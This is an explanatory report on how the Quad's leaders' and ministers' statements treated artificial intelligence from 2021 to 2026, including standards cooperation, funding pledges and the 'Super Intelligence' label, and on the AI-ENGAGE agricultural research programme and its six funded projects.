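# Artificial intelligence in Quad leaders' statements since 2021, and the AI-ENGAGE farm research programme

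## How the Quad works, and its AI principles and standards from 2021 to 2023

The Quad is a diplomatic grouping of Australia, India, Japan and the United States. It has no founding treaty or secretariat. China has called it an Asian version of NATO, but the South China Morning Post's *In joint statement, leaders of Quad nations target China's ambitions in region* pointed out that it is not a security alliance. The four countries first worked together on relief after the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004. The Government of Japan (2022) traces the format from that work to the first meeting of officials from all four countries in 2007, the revival of those meetings in 2017, the first foreign ministers' meeting in 2019 and the first leaders' meeting in March 2021. The leaders met by video on that occasion and again in March 2022. Their first four in-person summits were in Washington (September 2021),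 Tokyo (May 2022), Hiroshima (May 2023) and Wilmington, Delaware (September 2024).

Artificial intelligence has been on the Quad's agenda since 2021, but in the first few years the group's texts seldom mentioned it by name. AI appears in three of the eleven main texts that deal with technology from the 2021 to 2023 summits, in one sentence each, and in none of the leaders' statements.

A Quad leaders' statement is the text that all four leaders agree at a summit. It commits them politically but not legally. Hogeveen, Basu and colleagues (2024) observe in *Negotiating technical standards for artificial intelligence* that nobody can enforce such declarations, though they can shape what governments take up next. An accompanying fact sheet lists projects, often with sums of money and agencies that the statement leaves out. In a set of principles, the four governments describe how they think people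 should make or standardise technology, and invite companies, standards bodies and other countries to follow. In 2023 the leaders also issued a vision statement. According to *2023 Quad Leaders' Summit*, a page from Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, the vision statement gave their strategic vision, while the joint statement summarised the themes and outcomes of their discussion.

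Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Frontier-risk language is wording that names severe harms these models could cause, such as help with weapons or loss of human control. The Quad's texts of 2021 to 2023 contain no such language. They do use the words "responsible" and "trustworthy", but usually to describe something other than AI. Governments that apply these words to AI are judging whether it is safe, fair, transparent and accountable.

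### 2021: a working group, a contact group and the first principles

The leaders' first joint statement, *The Spirit of the Quad* (2021), dealt mostly with vaccines, climate and regional security. On technology they promised a working group "to facilitate cooperation on international standards and innovative technologies of the future". "Critical and emerging technologies" became the Quad's heading for AI, semiconductors, telecommunications, biotechnology, quantum technology and the like. In the White House's *Fact Sheet* (March 2021) the Critical and Emerging Technology Working Group has five tasks:

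- to develop a statement of principles on technology design, development and use
- to help coordinate the development of technology standards, including between the four national standards bodies
- to encourage cooperation on telecommunications, with a wider choice of equipment suppliers
- to help monitor trends in new technologies
- to convene talks on supply chains

Biotechnology is there as an example of a technology to watch. AI is in neither text.

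By the Washington summit in September, the group had divided its work into four efforts: technical standards, 5G, supply chains and "horizon-scanning" (keeping watch on new technologies). AI fell under technical standards. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (September 2021) includes a promise to set up "contact groups on Advanced Communications and Artificial Intelligence" to work on developing standards and on "foundational pre-standardization research". No other Quad summit text of 2021 mentions AI.

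The Quad's Washington statement (2021), issued the same day, describes the contact groups only as "sector-specific", without naming AI as one of the sectors. Both adjectives appear in it, but neither describes AI specifically. The leaders wanted to promote "trustworthy vendors" in telecommunications and approaches such as Open RAN, a way of building mobile networks from the equipment of several makers. They also hoped their new principles would guide the world "towards responsible, open, high-standards innovation" of every kind. Telecommunications may also explain the interest in AI standards. Infosecurity Magazine's *US-Led Quad Launches New Cyber Group* suggested reading the contact groups in light of the worry that Chinese engineers had done much to set the standards for 5G.

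The working group completed its first task with the *Quad Principles on Technology Design, Development, Governance, and Use* (2021). In them, the four governments reject "unfair discriminatory action" in the design and use of technology and oppose its misuse for authoritarian surveillance, terrorism or disinformation. They expect suppliers, vendors and distributors "to be trustworthy, transparent, and accountable in their practices", and they ask developers to build in safety and security from the design stage. The text doesn't mention AI, though much of it would suit a statement on AI ethics, and it asks for trustworthy suppliers rather than trustworthy systems. The line on terrorism comes closest to a warning about severe harm, but it covers people's misuse of any technology and doesn't address what a very capable AI system might do outside its makers' control.

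Later summaries have tended to add AI to the Quad's general statements on technology. The OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies that tracks AI policy, includes the 2021 principles in its database of AI initiatives, under the entry *Quad Principles on Technology Design, Development, Governance, and Use* (2025). Hogeveen and colleagues include the Quad in a list of some ten government statements on "responsible AI" between 2018 and 2022. They date its contribution to 2022, when neither of its main summit texts mentioned AI. Analysts at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, write of the four countries' interest in the "responsible development" of AI. That may well describe what the governments wanted, but the phrase is not in the Quad's texts of these years. These descriptions are defensible, since principles for all technology also cover AI, but agreeing on technology in general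 did not mean the four governments had agreed on anything specific to AI, such as how to test a model or when to withhold one.

### Tokyo 2022 and Hiroshima 2023

The Quad's Tokyo statement (2022) has a section on critical and emerging technologies that covers 5G, semiconductors, biotechnology and quantum technologies, but it doesn't mention AI or report on the contact group. The statement added an International Standards Cooperation Network, which mattered indirectly for AI. The network was part of an effort to keep the region's technology development "guided by our shared democratic values". The matching part of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2022) opens with a similarly general commitment to "responsible innovation in critical and emerging technologies". The fact sheet also shows that the Quad had grown within a year to six leader-level working groups, on health, climate, technology,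 cyber security, space and infrastructure.

The leaders had planned to meet next in Sydney but gathered in Hiroshima instead, on the sidelines of the G7 summit, as The Diplomat's *Instead of Sydney, Quad Gathers in Hiroshima* (2023) reported. That summit started the G7's own work on advanced AI, and ChatGPT had been public for about six months. Although these events might have prompted the Quad to address AI, its Hiroshima statement (2023) does not mention it in any of its 36 paragraphs. One paragraph covers technology standards, and in another the leaders promise joint research to help farmers "through emerging technologies". The Quad's *Vision Statement* of the same day is vaguer still. It lists "rapidly changing technology" among the region's challenges and describes "the transformational power of technology" as a means of reaching the UN's development goals.

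The White House's *Quad Leaders' Summit Fact Sheet* (2023) lists "AI, robotics, communications, and sensing" as research areas for AI-ENGAGE, the farm research programme that the Quad announced there. The "AI" in the programme's name stands for "Advancing Innovation". The fact sheet also refers to "responsible standards", but for commercial space activity.

The third mention is in a new set of principles, *Quad Principles on Critical and Emerging Technology Standards* (2023), in which the four governments affirm their support for "the use of diverse and inclusive data sets in the field of artificial intelligence". They present such data sets as a way to encourage standards that reflect "diverse views and voices", so the sentence is more an example of inclusiveness than a rule about training data. It sets no threshold or test and imposes no duty on anyone.

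Further down, the governments say they want standards to "prioritise trustworthy characteristics including managing unwanted bias, security-by-design, privacy and safety". The sentence covers all critical and emerging technologies, though the drafters may well have had AI in mind, since unwanted bias is a familiar worry about it. Of all the uses of "trustworthy" in these years, this one comes closest to what people mean by trustworthy AI, because it describes the technology rather than the firm that sells it.

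The Quad's own summary differs from the text of the principles. In the fact sheet, the White House described the principles as support for "private sector-led" standards. The principles use "industry-led", with a footnote that extends "industry" to academia, non-governmental organisations, civil society and standards organisations. The fact sheet also uses "open trade" where the principles use "free and fair market competition".

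### How cooperation on standards is meant to work

A technical standard is a document in which experts agree on how to design, use or test something, and which a recognised body then approves. Companies follow it voluntarily unless a government writes it into law. ANSI's *US Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) gives three examples of AI standards. ISO/IEC 22989 defines concepts and terms, ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing risk, and ISO/IEC 42001 describes a management system, meaning the procedures an organisation should have in place for its work with AI.

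Three international bodies write standards that bear on AI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) brings together 170 national standards bodies, according to its *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025). ISO and the IEC, its sister body for electrical technology, run a joint committee on AI called SC 42. ISO dates the committee to 2017 and lists ANSI, the American standards institute, as its secretariat. By November 2024 the committee was responsible for 33 published standards. Its working groups cover data, use cases and trustworthiness, among other subjects, according to a list from the Bureau of Indian Standards. The third body is the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. ITU's *Key international organizations align on AI standards* reports that all three bodies pledged in Seoul in December 2025 to cooperate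 on AI standards.

The Quad writes no standards. What its members can do is prepare together and then act separately in the bodies that do, roughly in this order:

1. Experts do the research that has to come before a draft. Someone must work out, for instance, how to measure whether an AI system treats two groups of people differently before a standard can call for the measurement. This is the "pre-standardization" work that the contact group on AI had in its remit.
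2. The four governments tell one another what is coming up in the standards bodies. This is the job of the standards network, which the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Critical and emerging technology* describes as a mechanism to increase "situational awareness, coordination, and influence".
3. Each country then works through its own national body, which can propose a standard, comment on drafts and vote. The Quad countries are four members of ISO among 170, so even when they agree they have to persuade others.
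4. Once the standard is out, companies adopt it if it helps them to sell or saves them from meeting different rules in every market. Governments may cite it in regulation or ask for it when they buy.

Governments care about voluntary standards because the World Trade Organization uses international standards as a benchmark when it assesses whether a country's rules are an unnecessary barrier to trade. A voluntary text can therefore determine which national rules are easy to defend. Governments can also gain influence by contributing early. Hogeveen and colleagues give the example of the ISO 27000 series, now the global benchmark for cyber security management. It grew out of a code of practice that a British government centre helped develop, which became a British standard in 1995 and an international one a decade later. The Quad presumably had this sort of influence in mind for AI.

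The Quad's 2023 principles limit how it may try to shape AI standards. In them, the four governments endorse the WTO's criteria for an international standard: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to developing countries. Openness means that every WTO member can take part, so the Quad can try to prepare better than China but cannot exclude it without breaking its own principles. Hogeveen and colleagues rank China with the European Union and the United States as one of three global leaders in AI standardisation.

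### What the standards work had produced by 2026

The public results on AI are limited, and the most recent concrete one dates from the Wilmington summit of September 2024. According to the fact sheet on the Indian prime minister's website, PMIndia (2024), a Standards Sub-Group had launched two "Track 1.5" dialogues, in which officials meet people from outside government, on AI and advanced communications. The subjects included "frameworks for AI conformity assessment". Conformity assessment means checking whether a product or organisation meets a standard, by testing, inspection or certification. The topic is sensible because a standard for trustworthy AI is of little use if no one can check a claim to meet it. SC 42 has a joint project with ISO's committee on conformity assessment to produce guidance for such schemes, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards. There is no public record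 of whether the Quad's dialogues fed into that project.

It is also unclear whether the sub-group replaced the 2021 contact group or sits above it. No joint proposal to SC 42, research paper or report on AI standards has appeared under either group's name. In August 2025, The Diplomat's *The Quad's Role Amid China-US Tech Competition* still cited the 2023 network and principles as the Quad's work on standards, and urged members to do something similar on operational matters, such as sharing best practice on complying with regulations. When the four foreign ministers met in New Delhi in May 2026, they called for "open, and interoperable architectures built on sound technical standards" to improve network security, as quoted in ANI's *Quad unveils new push on critical minerals, AI, energy security*.

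Some of this silence is unsurprising. Officials who share information about drafts and votes have no particular reason to publish it, and any position the four countries coordinated would appear in SC 42 as four national positions, not as a Quad position. The network may therefore have done more than the public record shows, but an outsider could not identify any AI standard whose wording it changed from what the four governments have published.

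## From the Wilmington Declaration to the Manila summit: AI pledges from 2024 to 2026

The Quad's leaders first mentioned AI by name in a summit statement at Wilmington, Delaware, on 21 September 2024, in two passages about AI as a research tool. The foreign ministers left AI out of their 2025 statements and brought it back in 2026, mainly as a supply-chain issue. The leaders' opening paragraph at the Manila summit in November 2026 referred to AI by a different name.

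### The Wilmington Declaration and its fact sheet

*The Wilmington Declaration* (2024), as published by the Biden administration, runs to about ten pages and has only a few lines on AI. They are on the fifth page, in the section on critical and emerging technologies, after longer passages on Open RAN and semiconductors. The leaders described AI-ENGAGE, their farm research programme, and announced more than $7.5 million for it. They also looked forward to launching Quad BioExplore, which would use AI to explore biological data. By comparison, the Quad countries had committed over $140 million to undersea cables in the Pacific since the previous summit.

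The leaders did not mention AI in their passages on cyber attacks, disinformation or terrorists' use of "new and emerging technologies". They promised to add "new technology and data" to a scheme that helps countries track ships in their waters. The fact sheet describes this as satellite-type imagery and "advanced analytic software", which could well involve machine learning, but neither text calls it AI.

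The White House's fact sheet has a heading for AI, with three items under it, and a fourth item under biotechnology:

- AI-ENGAGE, in nearly the same words as the declaration.
- Support for international efforts towards "safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems", and for "interoperability among artificial intelligence governance frameworks".
- The two dialogues on standards for AI and advanced communications.
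- BioExplore, with an initial $2 million.

The second item is the only one about how governments should handle AI. In it, the Quad refers to three outside efforts rather than proposing rules of its own: the Hiroshima AI Process, in which the G7 drew up principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI; a 2023 ministerial declaration from the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that met in New Delhi; and a UN General Assembly resolution on AI for sustainable development. "Interoperability" means that different countries' rules are compatible enough that a company that has met one set doesn't have to start from nothing with the next.

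The four foreign ministers had already agreed this wording two months earlier, in *Quad Foreign Ministers’ Meeting Joint Statement, Tokyo* (2024), which the Australian Foreign Minister published. The statement, dated 29 July, contains the same three references. The main difference is that the ministers wrote "We commit to further deepening international cooperation" on AI, whereas in the fact sheet the Quad only "seeks to" deepen it. The leaders left the subject out of their declaration.

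The Quad's fullest position on AI governance in 2024 appears in a ministers' statement and a fact sheet, not in the text the leaders agreed. The leaders may have seen no need to repeat what their ministers had just settled, and preferred to use the technology section for projects they could announce. Lack of space can't explain the omission, since the leaders' text also covers mpox vaccines, port conferences and the war in Gaza.

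### BioExplore and the research principles

In the declaration, the leaders described BioExplore as a funded mechanism for "joint AI-driven exploration of diverse non-human biological data" in all four countries. According to PM India's copy of the fact sheet, researchers would look for useful abilities in living organisms and turn them into products that could diagnose or treat disease, make crops hardier or generate clean energy. The four governments also wanted to build their own technical capacity.

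AI suits this kind of search because biologists can read an organism's genes much faster than they can find out what the genes do. A model trained on well-understood genes and proteins can pick out promising candidates among the rest, and a laboratory then tests the best ones. Pooling data from four countries with very different ecosystems would give such a model a wider range of data. Using only non-human data presumably exempts the project from the rules on people's medical and genetic records.

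Two million dollars would pay for a pilot but not a large research programme. Neither Wilmington text names an agency to run BioExplore or explains how the governments would share the cost or where the data would be kept.

The leaders also promised *Quad Principles for Research and Development Collaborations in Critical and Emerging Technologies* to underpin the project. According to the fact sheet, the principles would promote "sustainable, responsible, safe and secure collaborations" in biotechnology and other fields, within the Quad and across the region. A project like BioExplore needs principles like these because partners have to settle, for example, who may use a discovery that one country's scientists make from another country's plants or microbes.

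Neither BioExplore nor the principles appear in the ministers' joint statements of January 2025, July 2025 and May 2026, or in the leaders' Manila text. In May 2026 the ministers wrote about biomanufacturing, where BioExplore would have fitted, but only to support supply chains for key medicines. This is weak evidence that the governments dropped BioExplore, since AI-ENGAGE is missing from the same four texts and science agencies can run a small programme for years without a foreign minister mentioning it. The omissions do suggest that the ministers no longer wanted to publicise either project.

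### 2025: a new agenda and no summit

The Quad foreign ministers met in Washington in January 2025, at the start of Donald Trump's second term, and issued a two-paragraph statement. The *Joint Statement by the Quad Foreign Ministers*, as published by the Australian Foreign Minister, does not mention AI. Its closest reference is a commitment to strengthen "regional maritime, economic, and technology security in the face of increasing threats".

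The foreign ministers met again in Washington on 1 July 2025 and announced a "new, ambitious, and strong agenda" with four parts: security at sea and against cross-border threats, economic security, critical and emerging technology, and disaster relief. Health and climate, which had their own sections in the Wilmington Declaration, were not on the list. Technology was, but none of the initiatives in Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement from the Quad Foreign Ministers’ Meeting in Washington* (2025) clearly belongs under it. The ministers launched a Critical Minerals Initiative and promised work on maritime law enforcement, shared airlift and ports, but they didn't mention AI.

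The minerals initiative still mattered for AI. The ministers were worried about the "abrupt constriction" of supply chains and about relying on one country to process and refine minerals, many of which electronics makers need. When AI returned to the ministers' statements a year later, they linked it to the same concern.

In both of their 2025 statements, the ministers looked forward to a leaders' summit in India, which in July they still expected "later this year". It did not take place. The ministers met in New Delhi on 26 May 2026 and again set no date, Nation Thailand reported. There, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the Quad "a linchpin and a cornerstone of our global strategy" and said the four countries wanted "a forum of action", according to The Star's *Quad foreign ministers fight for relevance in New Delhi* (2026). Almost 26 months passed between the Wilmington and Manila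 summits, with no leaders' meeting in between at which anyone had to report on the AI projects announced at Wilmington.

### New Delhi, May 2026: AI as a supply-chain question

AI appears in two paragraphs of the New Delhi text, the Australian Foreign Minister's *Quad Foreign Ministers' Meeting Joint Statement* (2026). In one, the ministers listed it with 5G and 6G among the "next-generation technologies" they would support. They then listed their next work on standards, which covers communications standards, a workshop on digital identity and a dialogue on training people for standards work. The list does not include AI standards, the subject of one of the two dialogues in 2024.

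In the other paragraph the ministers called AI "a transformative force for our long-term prosperity" and said nobody could secure its benefits without reliable supply chains. They welcomed Pax Silica as "a pillar of our shared economic security agenda". This US-led initiative aims to secure the whole AI supply chain, from critical minerals and manufacturing to chips, computing power and networks.

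This is a change from Tokyo in 2024, where the ministers treated AI as something for governments to govern together and pointed to the G7 and the UN for how to do it. In their 2026 New Delhi statement, they dropped those references. On AI, they addressed only how their countries could secure the materials and machines to build it, though the two concerns are compatible.

The ministers met again in Manila on 22 July. The meeting lasted about an hour, according to the Japanese Foreign Ministry's *Japan-Australia-India-U.S. (Quad)* (2026). They discussed cooperation with ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries, according to the Australian Foreign Minister's *Joint Press Release on Cooperation with ASEAN by the Quad Foreign Ministers* (2026).

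### Atlanta, October 2026: the $85 million and the SI Accelerator

The Quad ministers announced the largest sum that the Quad has linked to AI in Atlanta on 31 October, at their third meeting of the year according to *Quad ministers tout progress on supply chains, critical minerals in Atlanta* (2026), by the Indian news agency IANS. Jha (2026), also writing for IANS, reported in *Quad unveils AI, minerals and maritime plans* that the ministers said they meant to spend over $85 million on technical help and finance to widen access to "trusted technology", partly through a new Quad SI Accelerator. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which a footnote equated with artificial intelligence.

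The money is for "trusted technology", and the Accelerator is one of the ways to spend it, so the share for AI could be anything up to the whole. Jha's opening sentence, however, describes all of it as assistance to expand access to trusted AI, and headlines about an AI aid plan followed. The figure is also only a statement of intent, since the four parliaments have not voted the money. At Wilmington the leaders acknowledged that funding for Quad projects had to go through each country's "respective budgetary processes", and nothing suggests that this money is exempt.

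Jha also noted that the ministers did not specify how much each country would give or how they would distribute the assistance. Without those details, it is hard to tell whether the money would pay for subscriptions to American models, computing power, training for officials or adapting models to local languages. These uses would help quite different people.

By 2024, the Quad had pledged about $20 million for a single Open RAN telephone network in Palau, a country of fewer than 20,000 people. The new sum is roughly four times that, for a region stretching from the Indian Ocean to the Pacific islands, though it is also about nine times what the leaders announced at Wilmington for AI-ENGAGE and BioExplore together. It may be enough for technical advice and some demonstration projects in several countries, but it would not build much infrastructure.

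Jha reports that the ministers made two further plans involving AI. One was to launch an effort to find chokepoints in chip and AI supply chains before these cause disruption. A chokepoint is a stage of production that depends on one or very few suppliers, so an accident or export ban there holds up every later stage. The Quad had already agreed in 2024 on a contingency network for semiconductor supply. The Atlanta plan extends the idea to AI hardware and focuses on finding weak points early.

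They would also choose priority countries for cooperation on 5G, 6G, Open RAN and "AI-enabled" radio networks, which use software trained on past traffic to help decide how to share out radio capacity. The ministers promised a pipeline of trusted 5G projects, but on AI-enabled networks they promised only to explore further cooperation.

Much of this was obviously about China. Shalal (2026), in *Indo-Pacific Quad ministers work on supply chains, denounce arbitrary export restrictions*, reported for Reuters that the ministers expressed grave concern about economic coercion through export restrictions but stopped short of calling out China. The chokepoint search fits that concern well, because an export restriction does most harm where there is no second supplier, and a list of such places shows where the four countries are exposed.

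### Manila, November 2026: "trusted Super Intelligence"

The leaders finally met on 17 November 2026, in Manila rather than in India as planned. Their *Quad Leaders’ Summit Joint Press Release* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026) has an opening paragraph, six bullet points and a short closing passage. AI takes up a much larger share of it than of the Wilmington Declaration. In the opening paragraph, the leaders said they were driving growth through new technologies, "including investments in and deployment of trusted Super Intelligence (SI)". "Trusted" is undefined there, as it was in Atlanta.

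In one of the six bullet points, the leaders affirmed the importance of the Accelerator and said its purpose is to "coordinate and fund efforts" that support access to trusted SI, its deployment and technical assistance across the Indo-Pacific. They did not give a sum, name the agency that would run it or say which countries would benefit first. Trump cited the commitment of more than $85 million at the summit, according to EconoTimes' *Quad Leaders Back AI Accelerator* (2026), so the total had apparently not changed since Atlanta. The leaders' text still did not include the breakdown that was missing in October.

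A footnote at the end of the Manila text reads, "In Australia, India, and Japan, ‘Super Intelligence’ refers to ‘artificial intelligence.’" The four ministers were still writing "AI" in New Delhi on 26 May but had switched to "SI" by 31 October. The footnote suggests that the new term came from the United States, the only member it does not list. The US government also uses the term outside the Quad. On the page that carries The White House's *Quad Leaders’ Summit Joint Press Release* (2026), the site menu lists "Lead the World in SI" as a top priority, though it still has a link to "AI.Gov" further down. The Manila text gives no reason for the change.

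The choice is confusing because researchers and philosophers already use "superintelligence" to mean AI that is far more capable than people at nearly everything. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the idea widely known, and much of the debate about losing control of AI concerns such systems. A reader who knows this meaning could take the Manila text as a promise by four heads of government to spread superintelligence around the Indo-Pacific.

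The leaders almost certainly meant nothing so dramatic. The Accelerator would support access, deployment and technical help, which makes sense for AI products that governments and firms can already buy. The footnote confirms this reading for Australia, India and Japan, but it does not cover American usage. The White House menu suggests that in Washington, too, "SI" is a new label for AI as a whole.

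The new label also means that the Quad's leaders will need another term, or a longer explanatory footnote, if they ever want to discuss AI that surpasses human abilities.

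## AI-ENGAGE, the joint research programme on AI for farming

AI-ENGAGE is the Quad's most concrete work on AI so far. The leaders promised it in May 2023, and by October 2025 six research teams had started projects such as finding diseased apple trees from the air and breeding hardier wheat. Each project gets only about $1 million for up to three years' work in three or four countries.

### From the Hiroshima pledge to the first grants

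Four science agencies run the programme: the US National Science Foundation (NSF), Australia's CSIRO, the Indian Council of Agricultural Research (ICAR) and the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST). NSF began by funding a workshop so that American researchers could meet colleagues from the other three countries and help decide what the programme should cover. The grant, $99,652 according to Penn State, ran from February 2024 to January 2025.

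The agencies signed a memorandum of cooperation on 5 August 2024. NSF's *AI-ENGAGE encourages collaboration on emerging technologies and agriculture* describes the programme as the Quad's first collaboration in "use-inspired basic research", or basic research chosen with a practical use in mind. ICAR's *MoUs with Multilateral Organization/ International Institutions* lists the memorandum as running until August 2029, which leaves time for another round of grants.

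The call for proposals opened on 20 September 2024, the day before the Wilmington summit, and closed on 22 January 2025 for teams with an American lead and a day later for other teams. JST's *Application Guidelines for Japan-based Researchers* (2024) gave May 2025 as the tentative date for the awards and the start of research. Research instead began on 1 October 2025, and JST (2026) announced the winners on 12 February 2026.

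NSF changed its account of the programme's purpose after a new US administration took office, though the programme's design stayed the same. At the launch in 2024, NSF's director called AI-ENGAGE a "research collaboration for global good". When NSF later announced the awards, it presented them as serving "the administration's goals of boosting national productivity".

### The rules of the call

NSF's *Special Guidelines for Submitting Joint Proposals under the Quad AI-ENGAGE Collaborative Research* required projects to advance AI, robotics, sensing or communications and apply the result to farming. A team could therefore have applied without using AI, for example with a new soil sensor, but all six winning projects use AI.

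Each team needed researchers from at least three Quad countries, and NSF promised to prioritise teams from all four. According to JST, the agencies received 46 proposals. Five of the 29 that involved all four countries won, compared with one of the 17 that involved three. The preference may explain the difference, but the numbers are small, so chance could also have played a part.

Each team of researchers wrote one proposal and sent copies to the agency of each country involved. NSF ran a single review for all the agencies, using its usual two criteria of how much a project would add to knowledge and how much it would benefit society. The other agencies could suggest reviewers and send observers, but NSF made the final choice of reviewers. A single review avoids a common problem in international research, in which one country funds a project and another rejects it. It also gave NSF more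 influence than its partners over the selection, although JST describes the final choice as a joint one.

Each agency pays only the researchers in its own country. For a single project, an American team could ask for up to $400,000, a Japanese team for ¥60 million and an Indian team for 30 million rupees. Australian teams could not ask for direct funding and had to apply to existing schemes instead. Robertson (2024), in *Advancing Innovations for Empowering NextGen Agriculture (AI-ENGAGE) Initiative*, named two: money to host foreign researchers in Australia, and CSIRO's Industry PhD Program. In another joint AI programme with NSF, however, CSIRO offered Australian teams up to A$850,000 for a larger project.

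NSF's call contains no conditions on the responsible use of AI. Applicants did not have to explain how they would test a model for errors or what would happen if a farmer lost a crop by following its advice. Reviewers could have raised such questions when judging a proposal's benefit to society, but the call did not require them to. The Quad's 2021 principles, under which developers should build in safety from the design stage, do not appear in the call either.

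There were more rules on data and research security, mostly from Japan. JST requires the institutions in a project to sign an agreement, normally within six months, on intellectual property, confidentiality, publication and liability for damage. Japanese lead researchers also had to take a course in research ethics and declare their other grants. NSF asked foreign partners for their CVs and lists of collaborators, but not for their other sources of funding, which might reveal a conflict of interest.

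### The six projects

The table combines the lists that NSF and JST published. All the lead researchers work in Quad countries.

| Project | Lead institutions | Farming problem | What the AI is to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEVA | Purdue (US), Tsukuba (Japan), Melbourne (Australia), IIT Kharagpur (India) | Disease in apple orchards | Recognise disease in drone images and guide robots that spray |
| BRIDGE | Iowa State (US), Tokyo (Japan), Queensland (Australia), Indian Agricultural Statistics Research Institute | Pests, weeds and diseases that farmers cannot identify | Identify them from a photo and give advice through a chatbot |
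| Smart Scout | Kansas State (US), Kobe (Japan), Southern Queensland (Australia), IIT Kharagpur (India) | Soybean plants that fall over before harvest | Detect fallen plants and pest damage, and estimate yield |
| HARVEST | Missouri S&T with Tennessee (US), Osaka (Japan), Melbourne (Australia), National Bureau of Agricultural Insect Resources (India) | Pests, disease and lack of water or nutrients in corn and rice | Combine data from sensors, drones and ground robots into early warnings |
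| Wheat breeding | Washington State (US), Tokyo (Japan), Indian Agricultural Statistics Research Institute | Wheat that copes badly with stress | Predict from a plant's DNA how well it will do |
| Fruit and vegetable breeding | Cornell (US), Tokyo (Japan), Adelaide (Australia), Punjab Agricultural University (India) | Slow, costly measurement of tomatoes, onions and strawberries | Measure the crops from images and predict their traits |

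CSIRO's *AI projects for future ready agriculture under Quad initiative* (2026) leaves India out of the Cornell project. This looks like a mistake, since NSF and JST both include India and the Punjab team has its grant.

The two breeding projects are for plant breeders, and farmers would benefit only later, through better seed. The wheat team uses genomic selection, in which breeders grow a set of plants, measure them and read markers across their DNA. A model then learns which patterns of markers go with high yield or resistance to stress, so breeders can discard weak seedlings without growing them to maturity. The method depends on good measurements, which the Cornell team wants to make cheaper. According to FindGrants, a website that reproduces NSF's award summaries, the Cornell team's models are meant to count tomatoes and strawberries and measure their size and shape from images, without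 damaging the fruit.

The other four projects would help people who are already growing a crop. In Kansas, one cause of fallen soybeans is the soybean stem borer, an insect that is hard to find because of how it feeds, according to Kansas State University's *K-State leads international collaboration for next-gen global agriculture solutions* (2026). Among the Smart Scout partners, the Americans are building the mobile camera system, the Japanese are building the model that recognises fallen plants, the Indians are working on yield estimates and displays, and the Australians are running trials on a demonstration farm. The partners also want the displays to show the AI's reasoning, a feature of trustworthy AI that the researchers chose themselves, so that farmers can judge whether to trust it.

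Purdue's apple project would use drones and ground robots. Its leader, Yu She, told Inside INdiana Business, in a report republished by Hoosier Ag Today, that the drones would first survey the orchard quickly but roughly. The ground robots would then go up to the suspect trees, check them for disease and spray only where they found it. Growers now often spray whole orchards, so the method could save them money and keep chemicals out of the soil.

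The HARVEST team plans a "digital twin", a virtual copy of a farm where a grower could test a strategy before risking a real crop.

### BRIDGE, from a photograph to a decision

Suppose a farmer finds an unfamiliar caterpillar on a corn plant and photographs it with a phone. An image model scores how well the photo matches each species it was trained to recognize. The Iowa State team already has such a tool, called Pest-ID. Draisey (2026) reports in *Iowa State University researchers, global partners create pest identification model* that Pest-ID was trained on 16 million images of insects and 15 million of weeds, and can identify 4,000 insect species and 1,500 weeds.

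The species with the highest score may still be wrong, and a farmer who acts on it could buy the wrong pesticide. The summary in the USDA National Agricultural Library's *AI-ENGAGE* includes a remedy called conformal prediction, which can turn a single answer into a shortlist. In its usual form, researchers run the finished model on labelled photos that were not used to train it, then set the passing score just low enough that the correct species passes in, say, 90% of cases. For a new photo, the app lists every species that passes. The farmer can be fairly confident if the list has only one name, but if it has six, it would be wise to take a better photo or ask an expert.

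The 90% figure holds only if the farmer's photos resemble the ones the researchers used to set the passing score. A score that works in Iowa may fail in Punjab, where the insects, crop varieties and light are different. The team therefore trains a general model on images from many countries and then adjusts it for each region. It also plans to use federated learning, in which each partner trains the model on its own data and shares only the changes to the model. This helps when farmers or governments don't want their data to leave the country.

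Once the farmer knows what the caterpillar is, a chatbot would explain in the farmer's language how to manage it. Its advice would follow integrated pest management, which combines pesticides with methods such as crop rotation and natural predators, and generally reserves spraying for cases where the damage would cost more than the treatment. The farmer would then decide whether to spray, wait or do something else. The shortlist does not prevent mistakes in the chatbot's advice, which could include the wrong dose even when the insect is correctly identified. Parts of the system should work without an internet connection.

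The four-country grant matters most for plant diseases, which Pest-ID does not yet cover. The Packer's *Agronomist in Your Pocket* reports that good, expert-checked images are scarcer for diseases than for insects or weeds, and that the team is building a worldwide collection with its partners in Australia, India and Japan. Arti Singh, who leads the project, told Draisey that her team could not gather millions of such images even with other universities' help, but that scientists abroad already have databases. Access to those databases is probably the best argument for AI-ENGAGE, because a larger grant to Iowa State alone would buy more computing power but not a record of diseases in Indian fields.

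### Following the money

The published funding totals for the programme differ. At Wilmington, the Quad leaders promised "an inaugural $7.5+ million in funding opportunities", a sentence JST reproduced in its briefing slides for applicants, *AI-ENGAGE 日本側研究者向け 公募説明会* (2024). In 2026, NSF reported a total of "over $6 million", made up of $2.4 million of its own money and $4 million from its partners.

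The first total was probably an estimate of the most the agencies might spend. At September 2024 exchange rates, the maximum funding for an American, a Japanese and an Indian team came to about $1.2 million per project. The agencies expected to fund five to seven projects, which would have cost between $5.9 million and $8.3 million if every team had received the maximum.

NSF's $2.4 million is six times its ceiling of $400,000. The money for a project can be split between universities. FindGrants lists $175,000 for Missouri S&T's part of HARVEST, so the University of Tennessee presumably receives the other $225,000.

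NSF, JST and CSIRO did not break down the partners' $4 million when they announced the awards, but the split can be roughly estimated. If all six Japanese teams received the maximum, they would get ¥360 million, or about $2.3 million at early 2026 rates. The only known Indian grant is the Punjab team's 25.1 million rupees, reported in HortiDaily's *India*. If the other five Indian teams received similar amounts, ICAR's share would be about $1.7 million. That would leave almost nothing for Australia, which fits the rule against direct Australian funding. The estimate could easily be off by a few hundred thousand dollars, since it assumes that Japan paid in full and that the Punjab grant is typical.

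The same figures explain much of the fall in the total from $7.5 million to about $6.4 million. The agencies chose six projects when they had allowed for up to seven, at least one Indian team received less than the maximum, and the yen and the rupee had lost value against the dollar.

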